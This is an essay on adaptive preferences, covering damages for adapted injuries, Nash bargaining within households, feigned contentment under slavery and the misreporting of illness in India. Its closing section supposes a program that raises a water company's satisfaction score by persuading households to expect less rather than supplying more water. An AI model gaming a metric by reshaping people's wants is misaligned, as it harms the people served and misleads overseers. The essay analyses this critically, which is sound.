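Enoch thinks the woman is worse off because living by one's own commitments makes a life better, and her choices lack this value. A welfarist could accept that and add autonomy to the list of things that are good for people. Enoch is more doubtful that a desire theory can reach the same result. If desires are like itches, it doesn't matter where they came from, and satisfying the woman's desire to go hungry does her as much good as satisfying any other.

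But we can't use Enoch's theory to determine whether the woman's community is unjust, because we have to know that before we can apply it. Someone who measures justice by satisfaction and finds the women satisfied will say there was no injustice, and so no reason to distrust their preferences. To answer him, we need another reason to think that women have a claim to a fair share of the food. Once we have established that claim, Enoch's theory can explain why the women's acceptance of a smaller share doesn't cancel it.

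He says the woman's lack of autonomy removes one of the usual reasons against interfering with her meals, but is not by itself a reason to interfere. She is not to blame, and interference may still do more harm than good, especially if she is only making the best of bad options.

### Damages for people who recover their spirits

Courts have to decide what to do about people who get used to an injury. When a careless driver paralyses a cyclist, the law in many countries gives the cyclist money for medical bills and lost earnings, and a further sum for pain and suffering. Ubel and Loewenstein (2008), in *Pain and Suffering Awards*, start from research suggesting that people quickly return to nearly normal levels of happiness even after becoming paraplegic or blind. They point out that the further sum ought to be small if it is literally for pain and suffering.

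An invented example shows how small the measured loss can be when an injured person adapts. It uses the WELLBY, the unit British officials use for one point of life satisfaction for one year, although courts do not price injuries this way. Two cyclists who each scored 8 out of 10 suffer the same injury and live for another 40 years. One stays at 4 for the rest of her life, a loss of 160 WELLBYs. The other scores 4 in the first year, 6 in the second and 8 from then on, a loss of 6 WELLBYs.

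| | Points lost in year 1 | Points lost in year 2 | Points lost in each later year | Total | Value at £13,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist who does not adapt | 4 | 4 | 4 | 160 | £2,080,000 |
| Cyclist who adapts | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | £78,000 |

Some legal scholars think adaptation is a reason to doubt large awards. Cass Sunstein argues that juries overestimate how long people will be unhappy after losing a limb or a sense, and underestimate the effects of lasting conditions such as chronic pain and depression. Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger oppose awards for the enjoyment of life that a disability supposedly takes away. They think these awards exaggerate the loss and encourage the belief that disabled people lead sad lives. Barnes makes a similar complaint about philosophers. A simpler argument for lower awards is that other people fund them, usually through insurance premiums,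 and can reasonably refuse to pay for misery that nobody feels.

Ubel and Loewenstein accept the evidence of adaptation but argue for larger awards than it would suggest. People reasonably care about more than their feelings, including what they are able to do, and losing an ability often makes no difference to happiness. The cyclist whose happiness has returned to 8 can no longer climb stairs or ride a bicycle. Sunstein also accepts that someone can lose an ability without becoming less happy, and that the law may compensate her for it, so his disagreement with Ubel and Loewenstein is narrower than it first seems. All three think that happiness is a poor measure of the whole loss, but Sunstein is more worried about juries that imagine unhappiness where there is none.

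People who have adapted may also still want what they lost. Enoch cites evidence that the philosopher Peter Railton collected about patients with colostomies, in which a surgeon redirects the bowel into a bag outside the body. Patients with permanent colostomies were happier than they had expected to be, and happier than those with temporary ones, but they would still have preferred to live without a colostomy. Although their feelings had recovered, this preference remained, so they had lost something even on a desire theory.

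Whether the cyclist's recovery should reduce her award depends on what the award is for. *Pain and Suffering* (1996), a law review article, distinguishes several possible purposes that usually lead to the same figure for lost money but to different figures for pain and suffering:

- If the purpose is to bring the victim back to her earlier level of welfare, and welfare means happiness, then a cyclist who is back at 8 needs nothing more.
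- If the purpose is to pay out what she would have insured herself for, the question is how much use extra money would be to her after the accident. She might not buy much cover against sadness that money cannot cure, but she would want enough for a ramp and an adapted car, however cheerful she expected to be.

The aim of making drivers take care, however, is a reason against limiting damages to lasting unhappiness. If drivers had to pay only for that, they would owe little for injuring resilient people. A defendant could also save money by delaying the trial until the victim had cheered up.

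Nobody applies this reasoning to property. If the driver had wrecked the cyclist's car, he would have to pay what it was worth even if she found that she enjoyed taking the bus. Damages for pain and suffering seem different mainly because their name mentions feelings. English courts separate pain and suffering from loss of amenity, the loss of things a person could do before. In West v Shephard (1963), the House of Lords upheld a large award to a woman whose brain injury had left her barely able to understand what had happened to her, so she could not have been very distressed about the abilities she had lost.

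American jurors may care about abilities as well as feelings, as Ubel and Loewenstein suggest people do. An article in Trial Magazine cites research that found jurors award more for pain and suffering the more they think about how an injury interferes with the plaintiff's life. The magazine is published by an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, who have an interest in winning bigger awards.

Putting a price on a lost ability is difficult without relying on how people feel about it. Ubel and Loewenstein propose dividing the decision into three judgements and giving each to the group most competent to make it. This is a sensible way to stop a jury from guessing how miserable a blind person must be, but someone must still decide how much an ability is worth. Sen faces the same difficulty in weighing literacy against health.

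### Power that prevents complaints

The cyclist knows that the driver injured her, but a person who has never thought of her treatment as wrong will not go to court. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that the ability to keep people from seeing their treatment as wrong is a form of power, and that political scientists had overlooked it.

Many political scientists had studied power by looking at who won open disputes. Others had pointed out that powerful people can also keep an issue off the agenda, so that a complaint never comes to a vote. Lukes added that power can prevent a complaint from forming, by shaping what people want and what they think is possible. If nobody in a village objects to the landlord's rents, a researcher who counts disputes will find no sign of the landlord's power, even if that power is the reason nobody thinks to object. Sen similarly warns against treating a lack of protest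 as evidence that there is no inequality.

One of Lukes's examples comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. A single company, US Steel, dominated Gary. It hardly had to campaign against controls, because its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. The comparison with East Chicago suggests what the people of Gary might have demanded if one company had not had so much power over them.

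The Gary example is better evidence that power can keep people silent than that it can change what they want. People in Gary may have wanted clean air all along and thought it pointless to ask, in which case the company kept their complaint off the agenda without changing their desires. Often there is also no second town to compare. A theorist who says that contented people would object if they were free of someone's power needs evidence of what they would want, or he can explain away any amount of contentment. In a passage that Enoch quotes, Lukes admits that talk of false consciousness and people's real interests can seem patronising, but denies that it is illiberal.

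Elster doubts that rulers can often produce contentment on purpose. But Sen's work on bargaining within families shows how a person's low regard for her own interests can benefit someone else even if nobody planned it.

### Bargaining for a share

Members of a household gain by cooperating, but they have to divide what they produce. Economists often study this with a model from the mathematician John Nash. Each person has a breakdown position, which is what they would get if the two failed to agree. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of their gains over the breakdown position as large as possible. Sen mentions that the two people reach the same result if they keep moving from one proposal to another as long as the move gives one of them a larger percentage gain than the other's percentage loss.

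Suppose that a wife and husband can produce 10 units of food together, and that neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If she gets x units, he gets 10 − x, and the product is

x × (10 − x)

This is largest when x is 5, so they share the food equally.

Sen thinks that the model leaves out how people understand their own interests. A woman brought up to think mainly of her family may count her husband's food as part of her own interest. Sen calls the effect the "perceived interest response": other things being equal, the less value a person places on her own wellbeing when she thinks about her interests, the worse the deal she gets. He gives the direction of the effect and not a formula, but Nash's model can supply one. If she gives three quarters of the weight to her own share and one quarter to his, then

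her perceived interest = 0.75x + 0.25(10 − x) = 2.5 + 0.5x

He still counts only his own share. The product is now (2.5 + 0.5x) × (10 − x), which is largest when x is 2.5. She gets 2.5 units and he gets 7.5.

| Her share | His share | Her perceived interest | Product | Her perceived interest plus his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 28.125 | 11.25 |
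| 1 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

Her share falls by half because each concession she makes raises his interest by a larger percentage than it lowers hers. If they start from an equal split and she gives up one unit, his interest rises from 5 to 6, a gain of 20%. Hers falls only from 5 to 4.5, a loss of 10%, because she is partly pleased that he has more. The split therefore keeps moving in his favour until her share reaches 2.5.

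Caring less about everything would not have this effect. If she halved every number on her scale, so that x units were worth 0.5x to her, the product would be 0.5x × (10 − x), which is still largest when x is 5. Her gains would be half as large, but every percentage would stay the same. In the example she is in a weaker position because she cares about her husband's share and he does not care about hers. An agreement that gave her no food would still be worth 2.5 to her, since he would eat, and if bargaining broke down she would lose his share as well as her own. Sen's response therefore does not apply to every kind of low expectation, at least in Nash's model.

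Her generosity leaves her with less only because it is one-sided. If he also gave a quarter of the weight to her share, his perceived interest would be 7.5 − 0.5x, and the solution would again be 5 units each.

The last column of the table shows the total an official would get by adding up the couple's perceived interests, as reported in a satisfaction survey. It would be 10 for the equal split and 11.25 for the split they reach. It would be highest if the wife got no food at all, because the official would count part of her husband's share twice. Leaving her to weigh things for herself, which Layard and De Neve call democratic, would in this case give the household a higher total for feeding her less.

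Two other responses in Sen's account make matters worse. A person with a worse breakdown position gets a worse deal. If the husband could get 2 units of food on his own and the wife could get none, she would get 4 units and he would get 6 even if she cared only about herself. If she gave his share a quarter of the weight, she would get 2 and he would get 8. People also get more when others think they contribute more, and families tend to notice money earned outside the home more than hours of cooking and childcare. These effects build up over time, because whoever does well in one period is likely to have more education and better work in the next, and so a stronger bargaining position. Sen notes that the disadvantage can also pass from one generation to the next.

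The wife in the example agrees to her 2.5 units and prefers them to no agreement. But her acceptance helped produce the division, so it is poor evidence that the division is fair. Sen is also sceptical of Nash's use of his own solution as a standard of fairness. Telling someone that she should accept less because she would be worse off without you may be effective, but Sen finds it "hardly overflowing with anything that can plausibly be called justice".

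### When acceptance does settle a claim

People can nevertheless give up what others owe them. A lender who says "forget about the £100" has cancelled the debt, and the borrower does no wrong by keeping the money. Philosophers and lawyers call this a waiver, and it is an act rather than a feeling. A lender who is still annoyed about a debt can waive it, and one who has forgotten the debt may be content without having waived it.

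Enoch explains that people have the power to give away their property or release others from a duty because without it they would have far less control over their own lives. The same explanation limits the power. Someone who hands his wallet to an armed robber has not made the robber its owner, however eagerly he hands it over. A waiver counts only if the person knows she has the claim and could have pressed it.

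Suppose the cyclist whose happiness is back at 8 learns from a lawyer that she could win a large sum, but decides she would rather not spend two years in court. She drops the case, and the driver no longer owes her the money. If she had never heard that injured people can sue, or if the driver were her employer and would have sacked her for suing, her failure to claim would not settle her grievance, even though she would be just as happy.

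What she has accepted also matters. Enoch returns to a case from Mill, who thought the state should leave polygamous Mormon marriages alone because the women had entered them voluntarily. A woman may agree to become a man's third wife because the only alternative in her community is to be single and despised. She has consented to marriage over staying single, and it would be cruel to leave her with only the worse option. But she has not consented to having only those two options, and can still complain about whoever limited them. She can give up only her own claims, so if she decides that she doesn't want an education, that does not release anyone from a duty to educate her daughters.

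Injustice may also have shaped a person's willingness to give up a claim. Enoch imagines a woman who would have liked to be a musician, but who turned to philosophy after someone lied to her about her talent. If she now lets people take her instruments, he thinks her permission may not have its full force, even if those people did not tell the lie. If she had simply lacked the talent, her permission would have its full force. She could also make the choice her own by learning about the lie and deciding that she still prefers philosophy.

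Understanding and endorsing one's situation is still not enough to waive a claim. A Stoic slave might know exactly what his master has done to him and be sincerely at peace with it. His contentment could then be his own in Enoch's sense, but he has waived nothing, because a slave has no way to press his claim and his master would not have to listen. Suppose instead that the master frees him, offers him his unpaid wages and lets him go wherever he likes. If he then decides to stay on as a paid servant and tells his former master to keep the back pay, the master no longer owes it to him.

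## Whether people in bad conditions are really content

A freed slave who says he is content and stays on as a paid servant shows by his choice that he means it. Most slaves who called themselves contented never had that choice. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, explains in his *Narrative* (1845) why they said it. Colonel Lloyd, on whose plantation Douglass lived as a child, owned so many people that he did not know them all by sight. He once met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man did not recognise him and said no. Two or three weeks later, an overseer told the man that he would be sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. The man never saw his family again. Masters also sent spies to find out what their slaves thought of them. As a result, Douglass says, slaves "almost universally say they are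 contented".

People often asked Douglass himself whether his master was kind, and he could not remember ever saying no. He did not think he was exactly lying, because he judged his master by the standard of other slaveholders nearby. So his answer came partly from fear and partly from a low standard of kindness.

Douglass also thought some slaves were really content. He believed a master who wanted a contented slave had to keep him from thinking. After Douglass learned to read, he was so miserable that he sometimes envied slaves who could not. A survey might have recorded much the same answer from a slave who was frightened, one who judged his life by a low standard, and one who did not mind his condition.

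### Answers given out of fear

The political scientist James Scott argues in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that what Douglass describes is normal wherever some people have great power over others. Servants, serfs and slaves say one thing in front of the powerful, which Scott calls the public transcript, and another among themselves, which he calls the hidden transcript. He finds the hidden transcript in songs, jokes, rumours and folk tales, many of which imagine the master humiliated or the social order reversed.

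Scott uses this material to argue against two versions of the claim that powerless people accept their position. In the "thick" version they believe their position is just, and in the "thin" version they believe only that it is inevitable. He thinks the thick version is almost never true, except in unusual conditions such as a prison camp that isolates people and watches them constantly. He finds the thin version more plausible but still doubts it, because people who can imagine the social order reversed do not think it has to be the way it is.

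If Scott is right, Sen's remark that inequality survives by turning its victims into allies applies to fewer people than it seems. A folk tale shows that somebody in a village was angry, but it doesn't show how many people were. Scott's approach also makes contentment hard to prove, because he can interpret any village's calm as hidden discontent.

The economist Timur Kuran calls the hiding of discontent "preference falsification", and shows how completely it can mislead an observer. In one of his examples, ten people all dislike their government. Each will protest once a certain share of the ten are already protesting, and these thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone. That makes 10%, which is too few for anyone else, so an official would see nine people with no complaint. If one of the two people with a threshold of 20% then becomes slightly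 bolder and will protest at 10%, she joins, which makes 20%. That brings in the next person, and so on until nine people are protesting, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. East Germans had hidden their discontent from each other as well as from the state. Kuran adds that such concealment can eventually change what people really want, because children who never hear a criticism may never think of it.

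Researchers can get around some of this fear with a list experiment. They show half of their respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many of the statements are true of them, so nobody has to reveal which. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 2.2, the sensitive statement is true of about 60% of people. Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in China in a 2024 study. Direct surveys there usually find over 90% support for the government, but the list experiments found 50% to 70% support for the Communist Party. Even that may be too high, since some respondents may distrust the list as well.

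Researchers have mostly used list experiments to study politics, and nobody knows how much fear inflates ordinary life satisfaction scores. It probably has little effect in an anonymous survey in Denmark, but a woman whose husband is listening while she answers is closer to Douglass's position.

Layard and De Neve can accept all of this, since a slave who lies about being content is not content, and they would want to know how he really feels. Feigned contentment is a serious problem only for officials who use satisfaction scores where an honest answer is risky. It also supports Baber's view that most people in bad conditions never stopped wanting something better.

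### Illness that people do not report

Sen's best-known evidence comes from health surveys, in which people have less reason to lie. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. *Morbidity in India since 1944*, by Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, describes it as the first public health survey in India. Sen later compared the widows' answers with the widowers'. The last column of the table is the first minus the second.

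| | Ill or in "indifferent" health | In "indifferent" health | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widowers | 48.5% | 45.6% | 2.9% |
| Widows | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Widows in Bengal reported much better health than widowers, but they were among the most deprived people in the country, so it is hard to believe that they were really so much healthier. Almost the whole difference came from people who said that their health was indifferent, a vaguer category than illness, which has fairly clear medical criteria. Nearly half of the widowers gave that answer and none of the widows did, though the two groups were about equally likely to say that they were ill. Sen thinks the widows had learned not to regard feeling unwell as worth mentioning.

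That is plausible, but nobody examined the widows to find out how ill they were. They may also have felt as bad as the widowers and thought it improper to say so, which would support Scott's view. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in Indian surveys one member of a household often answers for the others. If that happened in Singur, some of the figures may show what relatives noticed about the widows.

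Sen (2002) also compares whole states in *Health*, a short article for the *British Medical Journal* that contrasts the patient's "internal" view of health with the "external" view of doctors. Kerala has the highest literacy and the longest life expectancy in India, about 74 years when he wrote, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where schools and clinics are poor, has the lowest. Dasgupta, in *Systematic measurement error in self-reported health*, adds that Kerala's rate was about three times the national average in three successive national surveys, although its death rate was among the lowest in the country.

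A government that relied on people's own reports would therefore send its doctors to Kerala. Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors are better able to recognise an illness, while people without them regard a treatable condition as natural. He supports this with figures from the United States, where reported rates of the same illnesses are higher still.

If he is right, the least educated people should report less illness than they have. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, looked for this in three large Indian surveys carried out between 1995 and 2004. They found that people with no education reported more illness than the most educated on all four measures. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the odds of reporting an illness in the last 15 days were about 2.5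 times as high for people with no schooling as for people educated beyond secondary school, and the odds for the past year were about 1.5 times as high. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too dismissive of what people say about their own health.

This rules out the strongest version of Sen's claim, in which poor people notice so little of their illness that they appear healthier than everyone else. It does not show that they notice all of it. Suppose that people with no schooling are ill much more often but report only half of their illnesses:

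| | Really ill | Share of illness reported | Reported ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schooling | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Most schooling | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

In this invented case, the uneducated group still reports more illness than the educated group, which matches what Subramanian and colleagues found. The uneducated are actually ill 2.7 times as often, but the survey would show a ratio of only 1.5. An official who relied on the survey would send help to the right people, but too little of it.

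The results also depend on what counts as being badly off. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although poorer people die younger. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2002 study of Kerala in which Dilip found that people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest-spending ones. Perhaps money affects reporting more than schooling does, because it pays for a doctor to diagnose the illness. Illness may also raise a household's spending, which would explain part of the difference.

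Kerala may have more chronic disease. People there live longer, and in Dilip's study people over sixty had about four times the odds of illness of young adults. Treatment also keeps people with diabetes or heart disease alive, so surveys keep counting them as ill every year, whereas someone in Bihar who dies of the same disease is no longer counted. This must explain part of the threefold gap in reported illness, but age alone can't explain most of it. Suppose that 5% of people under sixty are ill and 20% of people over sixty. A state where 10% of the population is over sixty would report 6.5% illness, and one where 7% is over sixty would report about 6%. For the gap to be threefold, people in Kerala would need to have, or notice, far more illness at every age.

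In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) come closest to separating having an illness from noticing it. They used a 1995–96 survey of about 34,000 people over sixty, which recorded disabilities, chronic diseases and hospital stays as well as people's ratings of their own health. This let them compare the ratings of people with the same recorded problems. Women's ratings generally differed by region, but within a region Chen and Mahal found little sign that ratings differed by gender or education. The chronic diseases were also self-reported, so the comparison can miss undiagnosed illnesses.

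Their results suggest how Sen could be right and Subramanian and colleagues could be right too. People may judge their health by what is normal where they live, whatever their own schooling. Comparisons between neighbours would then be fairly reliable, but comparisons between Kerala and Bihar would not. But if gender has little effect within a region, the widows of Singur may not be typical of Indian women, at least not fifty years later.

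Medical tests check self-reports more directly. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) used a 2010 survey of people aged 45 and over in four states. Interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever diagnosed them with high blood pressure or chronic lung disease. Survey staff then took three blood pressure readings and used a breathing test to measure how well air flowed out of the lungs. Self-reports greatly understated both conditions. A researcher who used them to estimate how either disease affects something like earnings would underestimate the effect by more than 80%. An English study had found a smaller but still large error of 68% for high blood pressure.

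Many of these people had not adapted to anything. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and someone who has never seen a doctor can truthfully say that no doctor has diagnosed it. The tests support Sen's conclusion that people's reports can miss serious deprivation, but they give little support to his account of people who have lowered their desires to fit their circumstances. They also don't show that satisfaction scores mismeasure feelings, because a woman with undiagnosed high blood pressure may feel well until she has a stroke.

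Robeyns warns that adaptation can also distort capability measures, and Clark notes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that this problem usually goes undiscussed. If an interviewer asks the widows of Singur whether they are able to live in good health, their answers may be no more reliable than their answers about satisfaction. Sen's approach avoids the problem only where someone measures people's condition instead of asking them about it.

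### Correcting for how people use the scale

Anchoring vignettes can correct for different standards without having doctors examine respondents. Respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate several people in short invented stories. Everyone reads the same stories, so if two groups rate the characters differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues, who introduced the method in a 2004 paper, tried it by asking people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Answers ranged from no say to unlimited say. People in China claimed more say than people in Mexico, where voters had just removed a party that had governed for about seventy years. The respondents also rated how much say each of five other people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water.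 One was supporting an opposition candidate who looked likely to win and had promised to fix the problem, and another was collecting signatures for a petition. Moses, who had the least say, could not vote, thought that nobody in the government cared, and suffered in silence.

Roughly 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When King and colleagues placed all respondents relative to the five characters, the ranking of the two countries reversed, with the Mexicans now rated as having more say.

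The correction does not need any statistics. Suppose a Mexican and a Chinese respondent both answer "some say" about themselves. The Mexican respondent gives Moses "no say" and the woman with the petition "some say", so she is level with the woman. The Chinese respondent gives Moses "a lot of say", so he is below Moses. With five characters there are eleven possible positions: below the lowest, level with each of the five, in each of the four gaps between them, and above the highest.

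Dasgupta sets out the method's two assumptions. People must understand the stories in the same way, and they must judge the characters by the same standards they apply to themselves. The second assumption fails when someone has a reason, such as fear, to distort her answer about herself but not her answer about Moses. A Chinese respondent who was afraid to complain might have claimed more say than he thought he had, in which case the true gap was even wider. But vignettes could not have revealed what Lloyd's slaves really thought, because they would have rated a stranger's cruel master frankly and called their own kind.

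Dasgupta tested the second assumption on health ratings from 10,873 people in six Indian states, nearly half of whom had no formal education. Dasgupta used the vignettes to work out which groups overstated their ill health, and separately compared people's ratings with their measured weight and height, a timed walk and memory tests. Both methods gave the same pattern across social groups, which is good evidence that the assumption held. Tests in England and the United States have had mixed results. Dasgupta also found that education, income and other standard characteristics explained only part of the differences in how people used the scale, so correcting a group's average can leave large errors for the individuals in it.

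Not every error comes from lowered expectations, though. Indians in the survey also misstated their own height, and the error was smaller among richer and better educated people. Most of those who got it wrong had probably never been measured.

Vignettes compare people with each other, but a score can also mislead when one person's standard changes over time. The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik look for such changes in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?* (2025), using surveys that ask people to rate both their present lives and their lives some years ago. Suppose a woman answered 6 in 2020. In 2025 she answers 6 again, but says that her life in 2020 was a 4. If her memory is right, her life has improved by two points on the scale she uses now, even though she gave the same score in both years. Using this method, Prati and Senik conclude that Americans' wellbeing rose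 substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the average score hardly moved. They also use changing standards to explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction now as they did before the war.

The Ukrainian case matters most for adaptation, because it suggests that a disaster can leave a satisfaction score almost unchanged even though people know their lives have become much worse. But the method relies on memory. In an earlier paper, Prati and Senik found that people who are happy now tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved, and unhappy people how much theirs have declined. The woman who remembers a 4 may have forgotten how good 2020 was. Kahneman's day-by-day measurements also went against the idea that rising standards were hiding improvements in how people felt. Scales probably do shift after large changes, but nobody has a reliable estimate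 of how far.

Scale shift is a problem for the WELLBY, which treats a point as the same amount of wellbeing in every year. But it is not evidence of adaptive preferences, since people may still want what they had before.

### What people get used to

Sen and Nussbaum mostly treat adaptation as something that distorts poor people's judgement, whereas psychologists treat it as a normal response to both good and bad events that often helps people cope. Psychologists also find that adaptation is incomplete. Kahneman pointed out in 1999 that people still enjoy breakfast when it has become routine, and that a clumsy man who cuts himself shaving every morning still dislikes the cuts.

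Surveys mostly do not find that deprived people are content. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, people in Finland rated their lives at an average of 7.7 out of 10, and people in Afghanistan at 1.4. In a 2001 study, the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta, including slum dwellers, sex workers in brothels and people who slept on the street. They were more satisfied than an outsider would expect, but their overall satisfaction was still slightly on the negative side of the scale and below that of better-off groups. On average, they rated particular parts of their lives, such as their family relationships, positively.

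Getting used to an improvement is easier to study, because researchers can cause one. The charity TECHO builds small prefabricated houses for people in Latin American slums. Each has 18 square metres of space, a raised floor, a tin roof and no running water. In El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, TECHO could not build for every family that qualified, so it chose families by lottery. The economists Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga compared winners and losers in *The Half-Life of Happiness* (2018). Families who got a house became considerably more satisfied with their quality of life, but 60% of that gain had disappeared about eight months later.

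The houses were as dry as before, and in two of the three countries they had also improved children's health. Yet an official who surveyed the families late would have given the programme less than half the credit of one who surveyed them early. The result does not show whether the families had stopped noticing the dry floor or had begun to expect a better house. In a later paper, the same economists studied neighbours who had lost the lottery. At first, living near the new houses made these neighbours more likely to hope to improve their own, but the hope faded over the following months because they did not have the money. This is close to the fox giving up on the grapes, although the neighbours may still have wanted better houses after they stopped planning for them.

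If the poor person in the earlier transfer example adapted this much, their gain would shrink from 1 point to 0.4, no more than the rich person lost at first. The case for the transfer would then depend on how much the rich person adapted, which the experiment did not measure. The comparison is rough because the experiment involved houses rather than money.

People seem to get used to poverty itself much less. In a 2016 paper, the economists Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. The economists found no cause of poverty, such as losing a job, to which people adapted.

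This counts against the idea that people soon adapt to hardship, and it supports the view that satisfaction scores can reveal it. But it applies better to the German poor than to the women Sen had in mind. Someone who loses her job in Hamburg remembers having money and sees people with money every day. A woman who grew up in a village without clean water may never have been better off, so a panel study would have no fall to record. The Calcutta interviews did include people who had been poor for most of their lives, and they were not content either, but 83 interviews are too few to settle the question.

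Disability is the usual example of successful adaptation. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. They averaged 2.96, and a comparison group averaged 3.82. The paralysed group was clearly less happy, although writers often cite the study as proof that people recover completely. The psychologists had no record of how happy the paralysed people were before their accidents, so they could only compare them with other people.

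Panel studies do have that record. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) followed people in Britain who became disabled and estimated that they regained 30% to 50% of the wellbeing they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. Lucas (2007) used the same British survey and a German one, and found large falls in happiness with little recovery. By the more optimistic estimate, the cyclist who fell from 8 to 4 would settle somewhere between 5.2 and 6, so her award for lost happiness would be much larger than if she got back to 8.

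These are averages, and individuals differ a great deal. In the 1999 study that introduced the term "disability paradox", Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate or serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, which outsiders find surprisingly high. Many of these people attributed it to what they had learned from the disability or to a balance they had found between body, mind and spirit. Those who reported a poor quality of life often mentioned pain and fatigue. The interviews support Barnes's view that disabled people who say their lives are good usually have reasons that deserve consideration, but they don't support an official's assumption that everyone adjusts to disability.

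### Coming round to what has already happened

None of this directly tests Elster's mechanism, in which people unknowingly stop wanting what they cannot have. The psychologist Kristin Laurin has looked for a similar change in people's attitudes to new policies.

In a 2012 experiment, Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the change was certain to happen, others read that it would probably happen but might not, and a third group read nothing about its likelihood. Compared with the third group, people who thought the change was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who thought it might still fail were more hostile.

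Laurin then tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). She measured attitudes just before and after three expected changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain public places in Ontario, and Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Each time, people viewed the new situation more favourably once it had begun. The Ontario smokers also remembered smoking less in the newly banned places than they had reported before the ban, which made the ban seem less of a loss.

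The only thing that changed about plastic bottles on the day of the ban was that people could no longer buy them. This looks much like Eftekhari's error of thinking less of an option because it is unavailable. It is also the best evidence that Elster's process is real and does not require poverty or oppression. But the changes in attitude were fairly small, and Laurin measured them over days. Giving up bottled water is also easy, and it would be rash to conclude that people come to accept hunger in the same way.

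The speed limit experiment may help explain why the women in Andhra Pradesh began to protest. Once a government programme had shown them that clean water was possible, they were no longer certain to go without it, and people resist a restriction that they might escape. This explanation fits both Baber's and Nussbaum's accounts of the women.

### Whom the evidence helps

The German panel best supports the defenders of satisfaction. Poor people in Germany report low satisfaction, contrary to the standard fear that their scores would look fine. People in terrible conditions in Calcutta and Afghanistan also mostly say that their lives are bad. An official who directed help to the people with the lowest scores would reach many of those who need it.

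The scores are much worse at showing how much a change is worth. The families in the new houses, the Ukrainians and the people of Kerala all show that a score can stay level or move in the opposite direction while conditions change a great deal. These cases are enough to support Sen's objection, which requires only that satisfaction miss some serious deprivations. His claim that the most deprived people adapt the most has much weaker support.

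Laurin's studies support Elster's account, though the fox's change of preference may be more common among comfortable people facing small losses than among the oppressed. For people in very bad conditions, Scott's and Kuran's evidence and the lack of adaptation in Germany fit Baber's account at least as well as Elster's. These people want something better, know they are unlikely to get it, and sometimes have good reason to keep quiet.

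The objection from justice would be just as strong even if every contented answer were sincere, though it rarely has to rely on that. Lloyd's slave, for example, complained when someone asked how his master treated him.

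## What happens when AI systems are scored on satisfaction

A satisfaction score that stays level while conditions change can mislead an official who reads it once a year. It is riskier to make the score a target for a computer program that tries thousands of ways to raise it, because the easiest way may be to change what people expect.

Suppose 100 households each get 4 hours of water a day and think 10 hours is normal, so each has a score of 4 by the earlier formula. The water company has a budget of 400. Doubling a household's supply costs 40, and persuading it that 5 hours is normal costs 5. Either raises that household's score to 8.

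| How the company spends 400 | Households reached | Average score | Average hours supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better supply | 10 | (10 × 8 + 90 × 4) ÷ 100 = 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Persuasion | 80 | (80 × 8 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 7.2 | 4 |

Persuasion raises the average eight times as much for the same money, and would remain better value unless it cost more than 40 per household.

If the company gives the budget to a program that tries out pipe repairs and messages in a few streets and repeats whatever raised the score most, the program will soon spend everything on messages. It can do this without instructions to deceive anyone and without any concept of an expectation. Its objective creates an influence incentive, which is a reason to change what people want instead of serving what they already want. Elster, disagreeing with Lukes, doubted that rulers could often shape people's wants on purpose, but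 a program that learns by trial and error can shape them without having a purpose.

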